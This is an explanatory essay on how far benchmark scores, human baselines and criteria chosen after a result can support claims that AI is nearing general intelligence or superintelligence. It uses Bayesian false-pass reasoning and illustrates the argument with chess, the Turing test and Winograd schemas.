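# Benchmark Scores as Evidence of Approaching Superintelligence, and Criteria Chosen After a Model Succeeds

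## What a claim of approaching superintelligence rests on

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans across most cognitive fields, not just in a narrow one such as chess. Developers, journalists and critics argue about how close it is largely by citing test scores. When a company's new model does very well on a difficult exam, some people conclude that machines are nearing human-level intelligence or have already passed it, while others answer that the exam never measured intelligence. Both conclusions depend heavily on assumptions beyond the score itself, and most of the dispute is about those assumptions.

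### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. In the simplest case, the tasks are questions with known answers, and the score is the proportion the model gets right. The same score can reflect quite different behaviour. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two tasks on which a group of language models (systems that read and write text, like the one behind ChatGPT) averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, and some questions were much harder for them than others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

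Judging whether 83% is a high score requires a human baseline, the score people get on the same tasks. The baseline's meaning depends on who took the test and under what conditions, since 70% from volunteers with ten minutes and no books is not comparable to 70% from specialists with a week and a library. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state how long the human participants had, what resources they could use and, if they are described as experts, in which field. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, proposes giving people and machines the same instructions and tools, and drawing the people from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

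A description of a machine being tested also has to cover its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use during the test. Human candidates mostly need no such description. The same model can score differently in a harness that lets it run calculations and keep notes than in one that allows it a single reply. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede the awkward result that the intelligence one credits to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

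Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The standard protection is a held-out set of questions that the examiners keep private, but Burnell and colleagues complain that many of the better existing benchmarks are fully public.

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that top models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, which announced the company's new model in September 2026, listed 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and described both benchmarks as saturated. Scores like these show that a model can solve nearly all of a benchmark's problems, but not how much harder a problem it could solve, and they leave a later model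 almost no room to score higher.

### Two different thresholds

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. People still dispute its exact definition, and some organisations have written formal definitions that differ considerably.

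*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the statistician Irving John Good, defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. That argument is much of the reason why claims of approaching superintelligence attract so much attention. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* applies Good's reasoning to present models and focuses on whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself. Exam scores are only indirect evidence of that ability.

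Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among those fields, as well as creativity in science. Most later writers echo this definition, which leaves open what the intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not count them as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and because in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By the same reasoning, a machine that can do one thing no human can does not meet his definition.

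### From 90% to superintelligence

Suppose that examiners publish a new exam called Advanced Scientific Reasoning. It has 200 questions, a group of graduate students averaged 70% on it, and a new model answers 180 questions correctly, for a score of 90%. The usual argument runs:

1. The model passed these questions.
2. So it has the ability that the exam names.
3. So it has general ability.
4. So it is near or beyond the human range.

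The claim that the model passed these questions is close to plain observation, once someone has checked the answer key and described the harness. A slightly wider claim, that the model would do about as well on similar questions, needs more support. NIST calls the score on the actual questions "benchmark accuracy" and the expected score on the broader pool of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes chance variation in which questions the examiners picked. For the invented exam, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. This calculation assumes that the 200 questions are a random sample from the pool and that the model was not trained on them. If the exam leaked into the training data, the interval does not measure the model's accuracy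 on questions it has not seen.

Whether a high score shows "advanced scientific reasoning" depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An exam's name is not evidence of what it measures, since the examiners chose the name. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) recalls the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test" and accepted that this was a narrow place to start. We have long experience of what else a person who passes a given exam can usually do, but that experience may not carry over to machines. When NIST researchers analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, how hard the models found a question was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. NIST allows that the writers may have misjudged what people find hard. But if models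 do find different questions hard, a right answer to a "hard" question is weaker evidence about a model than about a student. Success on the same kind of reasoning in other formats would help, since quirks in the structure of a task can inflate or depress a score.

A claim of general ability goes much further, and one exam is little evidence for it. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, learning and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one of them to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The invented exam covers perhaps three or four of the ten. Existing benchmarks together cover more, but the same researchers find large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). People who score high on one mental test tend to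 score decently on others, but anyone who uses this pattern to infer a machine's general ability has to show that it holds for machines too.

A claim of approaching superintelligence also depends on which people the model is compared with. The model beat the graduate students' average by 20 points, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires a comparison with the best people in each field, and an ordinary baseline does not include them. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, because no practical sample captures the full scope of what humans can do. They also avoid using the top human score as the bar, since the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The exam also has a ceiling. People who already knew the answers wrote it, so we can't tell from a perfect score how much more the model could do.

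Calling superintelligence near also implies a distance that somebody could measure. Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), wrote that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". Brock doubts that intelligence comes in amounts. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, and 140 is not twice 70. He compares it with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. If benchmark scores are like that, a rise from 80% to 90% does not mean that a model has covered half the remaining distance. The objection is weaker against a plain ranking, because a system that outdid the leading experts in every field would be ahead of them even if nobody could say by how much.

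### Four dates

A score's strength as evidence also depends on when someone stated the criterion (the result they say would show AGI or superintelligence), when the examiners built the test, when the developer trained the model, and when people saw the result.

The dates of the test and the training show whether contamination was possible. If the examiners published the exam in March and the developer trained the model until June, the questions may have entered the training data. Even if they didn't, the developer could have prepared the model for exams of that type. An exam written after June avoids the leak, but the examiners will have seen how current models perform and may have picked questions with their strengths or failures in mind.

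Comparing the date of the criterion with the date of the result shows whether the criterion was fixed in advance. Suppose the 90% score came out in September. If a laboratory's director had written in January that 85% on an exam of this kind would show AGI, the score meets a criterion fixed in advance, though the questions may still have leaked. If the director first wrote this in October, the criterion came after the result, even if no questions had leaked. Checking the dates therefore can't replace checking for leaks, or the reverse. The date of the result is also harder to establish than it looks, because developers see their own scores before the public does. A criterion that a company announces a week before a launch may be based on results it already has.

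Some claims state no criterion, so nobody can check whether one was chosen after a model succeeded. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist at OpenAI, discussed AGI on a podcast of the investment firm a16z in August 2026. According to the show's summary, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he believes that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, and that most people have quietly adapted to capabilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago. The summary mentions AI's skill at finding security flaws and the prospect of AI improving itself, but it gives no result that marks the start of that era. The closest it comes to a criterion is that people would once have found today's capabilities unimaginable. This has some force, since people do get used to things, but nobody can now go back and ask them where they would have drawn the line.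 Achiam may still be right, but no test result could have counted against his claim.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went somewhat further at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He said he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". It is hard to see how a model could fail to meet a description that loose. OpenAI's charter, which Brock quotes, has a firmer definition that a model could fail to meet: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman would presumably respond that AGI has arrived in bits and pieces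 and not in the one big moment he had originally predicted, as he said in another remark reported by Fortune (2026). If he is right, any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it should still be set before the launch.

### Retroactive definition

Retroactive definition means choosing or changing a criterion because of a result already seen. Enthusiasts do this when they declare a test decisive after a model has passed it. Nobody had called Advanced Scientific Reasoning the mark of AGI before September, but in October an enthusiast says that only a general intelligence could pass it. Sceptics do it too, by dismissing a test once a model has passed. A critic who spent the spring citing the exam as something machines could not do now says it only ever required memory and pattern matching. The model's 180 correct answers are the same in both cases. Why the timing should matter is a question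 about probability.

People may still have good reasons to change their minds about a test after a model passes it. Finding the exam's questions in the training data counts against the score, no matter when someone finds them or whether they liked the result. The complaint that such exams only require memory is different, because it would apply equally to the graduate students who took the same exam, and the critic could have made it before the model passed. An enthusiast may also learn from an unexpected success that a task demanded more than anyone had thought. The enthusiast can then write down the new criterion, with the passing score and the harness, and apply it to an exam that nobody has built yet.

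## Why it matters whether a criterion was chosen before or after the result

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a passed test is worth. For a model that may or may not have general ability, it reads:

odds after a pass = odds before it × P(pass, if general) ÷ P(pass, if not general)

Suppose a system with general ability would pass a certain exam with probability 0.9, and a system without it would pass with probability 0.1 (the exam's false-pass rate). If a model passes, the odds that the model is general are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Someone who had given it a 10% chance of being general (odds of 1 to 9) should now give it 50%. A fail divides the odds by 9, so the 10% becomes about 1%.

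These figures are invented, and for a real exam both would be rough guesses, but they illustrate that an exam's strength comes mostly from a low false-pass rate. Changing the exam so that a general system always passed would raise the factor only from 9 to 10, while halving the false-pass rate to 0.05 would double it to 18. An exam that people find hard may still have a high false-pass rate, because a machine may have an easier way to reach the answers than they do.

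The starting odds matter too. Someone who had given the model one chance in a thousand would put it at just under 1% after the pass. Two people can agree on how strong the evidence from an exam is and still disagree about how capable the model is. The starting odds for superintelligence can't be better than those for general ability, and will usually be much worse.

### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

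The philosopher of science Karl Popper reached a similar idea without the arithmetic. In the lecture *Science* (1957), he recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child, but he explained the case at once by his theory of inferiority feelings and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one equally well, so the factor in Bayes' rule was 1 and neither man's behaviour was evidence for the theory.

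Einstein's theory of gravitation made a risky prediction, and Adler's theory did not. Einstein's theory implied that light passing near the sun bends by a definite amount, but the photographs from the 1919 eclipse could have shown no bending, as most people before Einstein would have expected. Popper wanted confirmations to count only when they come from risky predictions like this one. He would have rejected the calculation above, because he did not think that evidence could make a theory probable, but both approaches imply that a test is worth little if a false theory would easily pass it.

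The philosopher Deborah Mayo has made Popper's notion of risk more exact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains, she calls a test of a hypothesis severe to the extent that the hypothesis is unlikely to pass if it is false. On her account, severity depends on the whole procedure, including how someone chose the hypothesis and the test. A benchmark with good questions and a correct answer key can therefore fail to be a severe test if someone chose the hypothesis or the benchmark in a biased way.

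The strength of the evidence also depends on which hypothesis the test rules out. In *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science* (2014), the statistician Andrew Gelman contrasts two ways of working. In one, a researcher rejects a "null" hypothesis, such as that a treatment does nothing, and treats the rejection as support for a favoured theory. In the other, the researcher derives specific predictions from the favoured theory and tests those. A score of 90% easily rules out that a model guessed at random, but it does much less to separate general ability from the many other explanations, such as the model having read many similar exams.

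### A target painted round the bullet holes

Rubin's *Does It Matter If Hypothesizing Is Secretly Post Hoc* uses the story of the Texas sharpshooter to illustrate what can go wrong when researchers form their hypotheses after seeing their results. The sharpshooter fires at a barn wall while nobody is looking, paints targets around the holes, and then shows them to his friends as proof of his aim. Someone who calls an exam decisive only after a model has passed it may be doing the same thing.

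Suppose the model took 20 independent exams, each with the same probabilities of passing: 0.9 for a general system and 0.1 for a system without general ability. An enthusiast then picks out one that the model passed. This is evidence only that the model passed at least one of the 20. A system without general ability fails all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so it passes at least one about 88% of the time. A general system almost always passes at least one. The odds that the model is general therefore rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.14, and someone who initially thought this 10% likely should now think it about 11% likely.

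The procedure's false-pass rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.88, even though the exam the enthusiast cites has the same questions and the same score as before.

Publishing all 20 results would solve the problem. Each pass would multiply the odds by 9 and each failure would divide them by 9, so ten passes and ten failures would leave the odds unchanged. Eleven passes and nine failures would multiply them by 81. One pass and 19 failures would be overwhelming evidence against general ability. When the audience sees one pass and doesn't know the other 19 results, the odds rise by a factor of 1.14. Unreported failures at open mathematics problems create the same difficulty.

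Psychologists call the research version of this "hypothesising after the results are known", or HARKing. Norbert Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. Kerr's survey data suggested that at least some forms were widespread and that researchers widely considered them inappropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and weaning, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found some high correlations, but with so many pairs, chance alone would probably have produced a few. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

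An enthusiast who says in October that the criterion is new is not HARKing in Kerr's sense, because they aren't misleading anyone about the order of events. But the audience still doesn't know how many other exams there were.

The same problem can arise even if nobody searched through 20 results. Gelman and another statistician, Eric Loken, describe a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The error rate has to account for the analyses the researcher would have run. If our enthusiast looked at only one exam but would have made the same announcement after a pass on any of the other 19, the false-pass rate is still 0.88. It is hard to check what someone would have announced after a different result, but nobody has to guess if the criterion was stated in advance.

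Searching through results does not always make the reported findings less reliable. Mohseni's *HARKing*, a later paper with the same main title as Kerr's, measures reliability by the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false. Mohseni shows that HARKing can lower this rate as well as raise it, depending on whether the hypotheses researchers pick after seeing the data were more or less likely to be true to begin with than the ones they would have picked before. For instance, if studies have a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 6% of their significant findings are false when half of the hypotheses are true, and 36% when only a tenth are.

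This defence doesn't help the enthusiast much. In the infant study, each correlation concerns a different hypothesis, and a failure to link weaning with nail biting has little bearing on whether nursing affects school adjustment. But the 20 exams all concern the same hypothesis, that the model has general ability, so hiding 19 failures hides evidence against the claim the pass is meant to support. Mohseni's argument does apply to the choice of criterion, since people may know more about what an exam requires after a model has taken it.

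### What correlation between tests changes

The figure of 1.14 assumes that exam results are independent once general ability is accounted for, but real exams overlap. If the 20 exams are so similar that a model passes either all of them or none, a non-general system has only a 0.1 chance of passing, and picking the best result doesn't raise that chance. In an intermediate case, the exams fall into five groups of four, with identical results within each group and independent results between groups. The enthusiast then has five chances to find a pass, and the false-pass rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

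Correlation between exams can also raise the chance of finding a false pass. Suppose there are ten exams in ten narrow specialities, and non-general systems each excel at exactly one, with equal numbers in each speciality. Every exam then has a false-pass rate of 0.1, but an enthusiast who chooses the exam after seeing a system's results is certain to find one it passed.

| What the pass is | False-pass rate of the procedure | Factor on the odds | A 10% belief becomes |
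|---|---|---|---|
| One exam named in advance | 0.10 | 9 | 50% |
| Any of 20 exams with identical results | 0.10 | 9 | 50% |
| Any of 20 exams in five groups | 0.41 | 2.4 | 21% |
| Any of 20 independent exams | 0.88 | 1.14 | 11% |
| Any of ten exams, one per specialist | 1.00 | 1 | 10% |

An enthusiast might reasonably reply that the choice of exam hardly matters because leading models do well on nearly all of them. But if the exams are near-copies of one another, 20 passes provide little more evidence than one, and the factor is about 9, not 9²⁰. Someone who defends the choice of exam by pointing to the correlation between exams can't also count each exam as separate evidence.

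The cause of the correlation also matters. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that pieces of evidence can look independent when they actually depend on shared data or a shared model lineage. If 20 exams draw on the same collection of old questions and a model has trained on that collection, it may pass all 20 without having any of the abilities they are meant to test. The results would correlate strongly, and the false-pass rate for the whole set would be far above 0.1.

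### When a pass justifies demoting the test

Sceptics also revise their criteria, and sometimes they are right to. Suppose that after the model succeeds, researchers give the exam to 100 simple programs that can only look up similar past questions and that everyone agrees lack general ability. If 60 of them pass, the false-pass rate is now about 0.6, so the factor falls from 9 to 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and a belief that started at 10% should rise only to about 14%. Giving the exam less weight is justified even though the change came after the model's success, and even if the researchers were hoping for it, because the 60 passes would weaken the exam as evidence whatever the model had scored.

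Physicists did something comparable with the eclipse of 1919. Expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe each produced a result that agreed with Einstein's prediction, but a second result from Brazil appeared to refute it. The astronomers excluded that result, arguing that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror in the instrument. Mayo defends the exclusion, though it looks like the kind of rescue Popper warned against, because the claim that the mirror was faulty had itself passed a severe test. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that another philosopher, Robert Hudson, disputes how good the evidence about the mirror was, and the exclusion should be judged on that evidence.

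The case is different when the sceptic rejects the exam only because a machine passed it. The sceptic is then arguing that the exam does not require general intelligence because a model without general intelligence passed, but whether the model has general intelligence is the point in dispute.

A more careful sceptic can reasonably think less of an exam just because a model passed it. Suppose that in the spring a critic thought the exam's false-pass rate was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. A non-general system then had a 0.35 chance of passing, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is general by 0.9 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.6. The critic's confidence that the model is general should rise from 10% to 22%, and their confidence that the exam is weak, with a false-pass rate of 0.6, should rise from 50% to 78%.

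But the critic can't then use this lower opinion to shrink the same pass's factor further, because that would count one result twice. The earlier doubts already lowered the factor from 9 to 2.6, and a critic who had no such doubts in the spring should use the full 9. The lower opinion applies to the next model's result. If that model is unrelated to the first, its pass would have a factor of about 1.8, which is a good reason to build a harder test, as the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have done.

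Critics who explain away one success after another, saying that chess needed only search and the exam only memory, risk what Imre Lakatos called a degenerating research programme, in which people devise theories only to accommodate facts they already know. In a 1973 radio talk, available on LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience* page, Lakatos judged whole programmes by whether they predict new facts. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men were dead. "Exams only test memory" meets this standard if it leads to a prediction, such as that the model's score will collapse on questions nobody could have memorised. If the score doesn't collapse, that counts against the explanation.

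Lakatos was more patient than Popper and thought a young research programme might need decades before it predicted anything new. A sceptic with an unfinished theory of what machines lack can fairly ask for the same patience, and so can an enthusiast with an unfinished theory of general intelligence, but neither theory yet warrants much confidence.

### The objection that only content matters

Many philosophers think that when a hypothesis was proposed doesn't affect how strongly the evidence supports it. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought it looks real because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and the extra support comes from that reason. By the same argument, if "85% on this exam shows general ability" is a good criterion, it is equally good whether it was chosen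 before or after a model reached that score.

A claim can be strongly supported by facts that were known before it was made. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and Worrall observes in *Theory Change in Science* that all serious commentators still count the explanation as important support for general relativity, at least as strong as any successful prediction of something new. Mayo gives the simpler example of someone who calculates a class's average test score and announces it. The announced average was bound to fit the scores because it came from them, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false.

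Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that the time-order of theory and evidence affects how well the evidence confirms the theory. He responds to a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher in which two people predict that the hundredth toss of a coin will come up heads. One correctly called the first 99 tosses in advance, while the other watched those tosses and recites the results. Most of us would trust the first person's prediction much more. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct calls are evidence of a reliable method, and reciting known results isn't. Worrall replies that the example doesn't show that time-order matters in any scientifically significant way.

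Another philosopher, Marc Lange, changed the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Both people now predict tails for the hundredth, and the difference in trust nearly disappears because anyone can see the pattern.

I think the objection is right when we can inspect everything. Say two people state the same criterion, one in January and one in October. If we know the exam's false-pass rate and all the other results, the dates add no evidence, because Bayes' rule has no term for when a criterion was stated.

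Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a flawed method only when nothing guards against overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the data along with the real pattern. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor, who builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who sees all the data first. Their theories can be compared by Akaike score, which rewards a close fit and subtracts a penalty for each adjustable parameter. If we can calculate both scores, it no longer matters who predicted and who accommodated. We can rarely do that with claims about AI. When we can't, because we don't know the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to predict better than Annie's.

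A definition of general intelligence also has adjustable parameters: the exam, the pass mark and the harness. Five exams, four possible pass marks and two harnesses give 40 possible criteria, and a person who has already seen the scores can choose one that the new model just meets. Worrall makes a related point about physics. When physicists use the pattern of light and dark bands in an experiment with sodium light to calculate the light's wavelength, the pattern supports the wave theory with that wavelength only if the wave theory already has support from elsewhere. Similarly, once someone has used a score to decide where general intelligence begins, that score is not further evidence that a model has reached it.

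Peter Lipton, also a philosopher, stressed a subtler danger he called fudging. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. People who force a theory to fit in this way may not notice how awkward the result is, so an outsider has reason to be wary even when the theory looks acceptable. I think this applies to AI enthusiasts and sceptics, most of whom aren't picking through a list of results in bad faith.

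The date a criterion was chosen matters mainly because it shows whether the result could have influenced the choice. We use the date as a proxy because we can't observe how the choice was made. *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* (Barnes, 2022) mentions a similar view held by Peter Achinstein, who attributes the appeal of prediction to the procedure people used to select the evidence.

Like any proxy, the date of a criterion sometimes misleads. A researcher who spent September at sea and wrote down a criterion in October, before hearing the result, chose it late, but the result didn't influence the choice. Someone who announced 20 criteria in January and would accept a pass on any one of them chose early, but still has a false-pass rate of 0.88. Choosing early also doesn't help if the criterion is too vague to fail, like Brockman's description of AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing". Popper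 called it a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail.

Choosing a criterion early also has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument that accommodation can be better than prediction, because researchers with no prediction to vindicate have less reason to manipulate their data. Benchmark results can be distorted without any dishonesty, since a developer who learns in January which exam will count may have until September to train for it. If that training raises the false-pass rate from 0.1 to 0.45, the factor drops from 9 to 2. Examiners can reduce the problem by announcing the kind of task and the pass mark early while keeping the questions private.

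Sometimes nobody could have stated a good criterion in advance. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, argues that in speculative fields such as the study of eating behaviour, theories are fuzzy and researchers should expect to learn from data instead of testing one precise hypothesis. The study of general intelligence in machines is at least as speculative. A criterion chosen after the result can be sound there if the reasons for it don't depend on which models passed and if the other results are disclosed. The case for it is stronger if it also works on results that weren't used to choose it.

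### Judging a revised criterion

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts a four-step procedure from psychological testing. Researchers define the inference they want to draw, specify the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence. The version below is for criteria that someone has changed, in either direction, after seeing a result.

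1. Write down the old criterion, the new one, and the claim about the model that the new one is supposed to support or block. "The exam is flawed" and "the model lacks general ability" are different claims.
2. Find out what the person knew when making the change, and which other results they could have used instead. If they won't say, treat the result as a pick from several, and discount it accordingly.
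3. Look for a reason that doesn't assume the answer about this model. It should still make sense if the model had got the opposite result, and it should apply equally to people and to older machines.
4. Estimate the false-pass rate again, for the whole procedure and not just the exam. If new evidence raises it to 0.6, say so and use the factor of 1.5. If there is no new evidence, keep the old factor.
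5. Try the revised criterion on fresh tasks, chosen so that the rival explanations predict different scores. Reynolds points out that "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about a supplied text" may fit every scored item equally well, in which case more items of the same kind won't separate them.

Reynolds also recommends saying whether a claim is supported, defeated or unresolved, and why. The October enthusiast's claim is unresolved until a model takes the fresh test. The critic's claim that the exam needed only memory is also unresolved, unless somebody has already shown that simple programs can pass it.

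## The record of tests named in advance, from chess to public bets

Chess, the Turing test and Winograd schemas had prominent backers as tests of machine intelligence before any machine passed them. All three have since lost standing, some for better reasons than others.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, argued that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". That year Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. AGIRecord, a website that catalogues predictions about AI, lists the prediction as incorrect, since the strongest programs of 1968 played well below master level.

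Given the hardware of the 1950s, it was reasonable to link chess with thought. The Computer History Museum explains that early researchers saw computers were far too slow to win by trying every line of play, so they looked for ways to give programs human knowledge of the game and rules of thumb for discarding bad moves. If a program could play well only by thinking about chess roughly as people do, a champion program would reveal a lot about thinking.

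Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He was in effect treating championship chess as a test that a program without general intelligence would almost never pass.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, when an earlier version won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't, just as one can fly without flapping wings. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that chess programs were "substituting large amounts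 of computation for understanding", in a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki.

Hofstadter changed his criterion after seeing a result, but he had good evidence for the change. Everyone agreed that Deep Blue lacked general ability, and anyone could confirm this by giving it a task other than chess, so the argument wasn't circular. Chess stopped being a credible test because machines without general ability were likely to pass it, which also showed that Hofstadter's own forecast was wrong.

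### The Turing test

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if interrogators can't reliably tell them apart, we have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and not the machine. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A machine meets that figure if it fools people 30% of the time.

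For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side, then picked the one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine.

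| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a control. If interrogators were only guessing, any machine could score about 50%, but ELIZA scored 23%, so they could evidently detect a weak machine.

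This comparison works less well with Turing's 30% figure. ELIZA came within three points of that figure among the Prolific workers, and both newer models exceeded it overall even without a persona. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), interrogators judged one witness at a time. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, and real people did in 66%. Whether GPT-4 had passed the test depended on whether its score was compared with chance or with the human score. The three-party design removes that ambiguity because every game compares the model directly with a person.

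The persona was a set of written instructions to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. It doubled GPT-4.5's score. The researchers picked it after trying five prompts and seven models, then tested it on new participants, which guards against a lucky choice. They answer the complaint that the prompt's writers deserve the credit by saying that ELIZA's programmers deserve the credit for ELIZA too. That seems fair, since a prompt is part of the system under test. But the persona's effect is a good reason to doubt that the game measures intelligence, because the instructions didn't improve the model's reasoning and required it to hide much of what it knew.

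The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was among the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

Many critics had said something similar long before any machine passed the Turing test. Jones and Bergen trace the objection that people are too easily fooled back to 1964, and in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up every reply in a vast stored list. People who already held these views did not change their criteria in 2025.

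However, the evidence for a high false-pass rate is weaker here than it was for chess. ELIZA, the one system everyone agrees lacks general intelligence, failed the test, and whether GPT-4.5 lacks it is disputed. The findings about the persona and the small talk are reasons to give the five-minute game less weight, but they are weak evidence about a two-hour game with expert interrogators. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) says the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI and proposes a new version. Revising the test is more useful than dismissing every form of it because a machine won the short one.

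### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011, partly because he wanted a test that didn't reward deception. One well-known item reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The test taker has to say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase, so guessing scores 50%. If "big" becomes "small", the answer switches from the trophy to the suitcase. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so grammar doesn't help, and a reader has to know something about how objects fit into containers.

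The strongest form of Levesque's claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be thinking in the full sense we normally reserve for people. This amounts to a public claim that the test's false-pass rate is very low.

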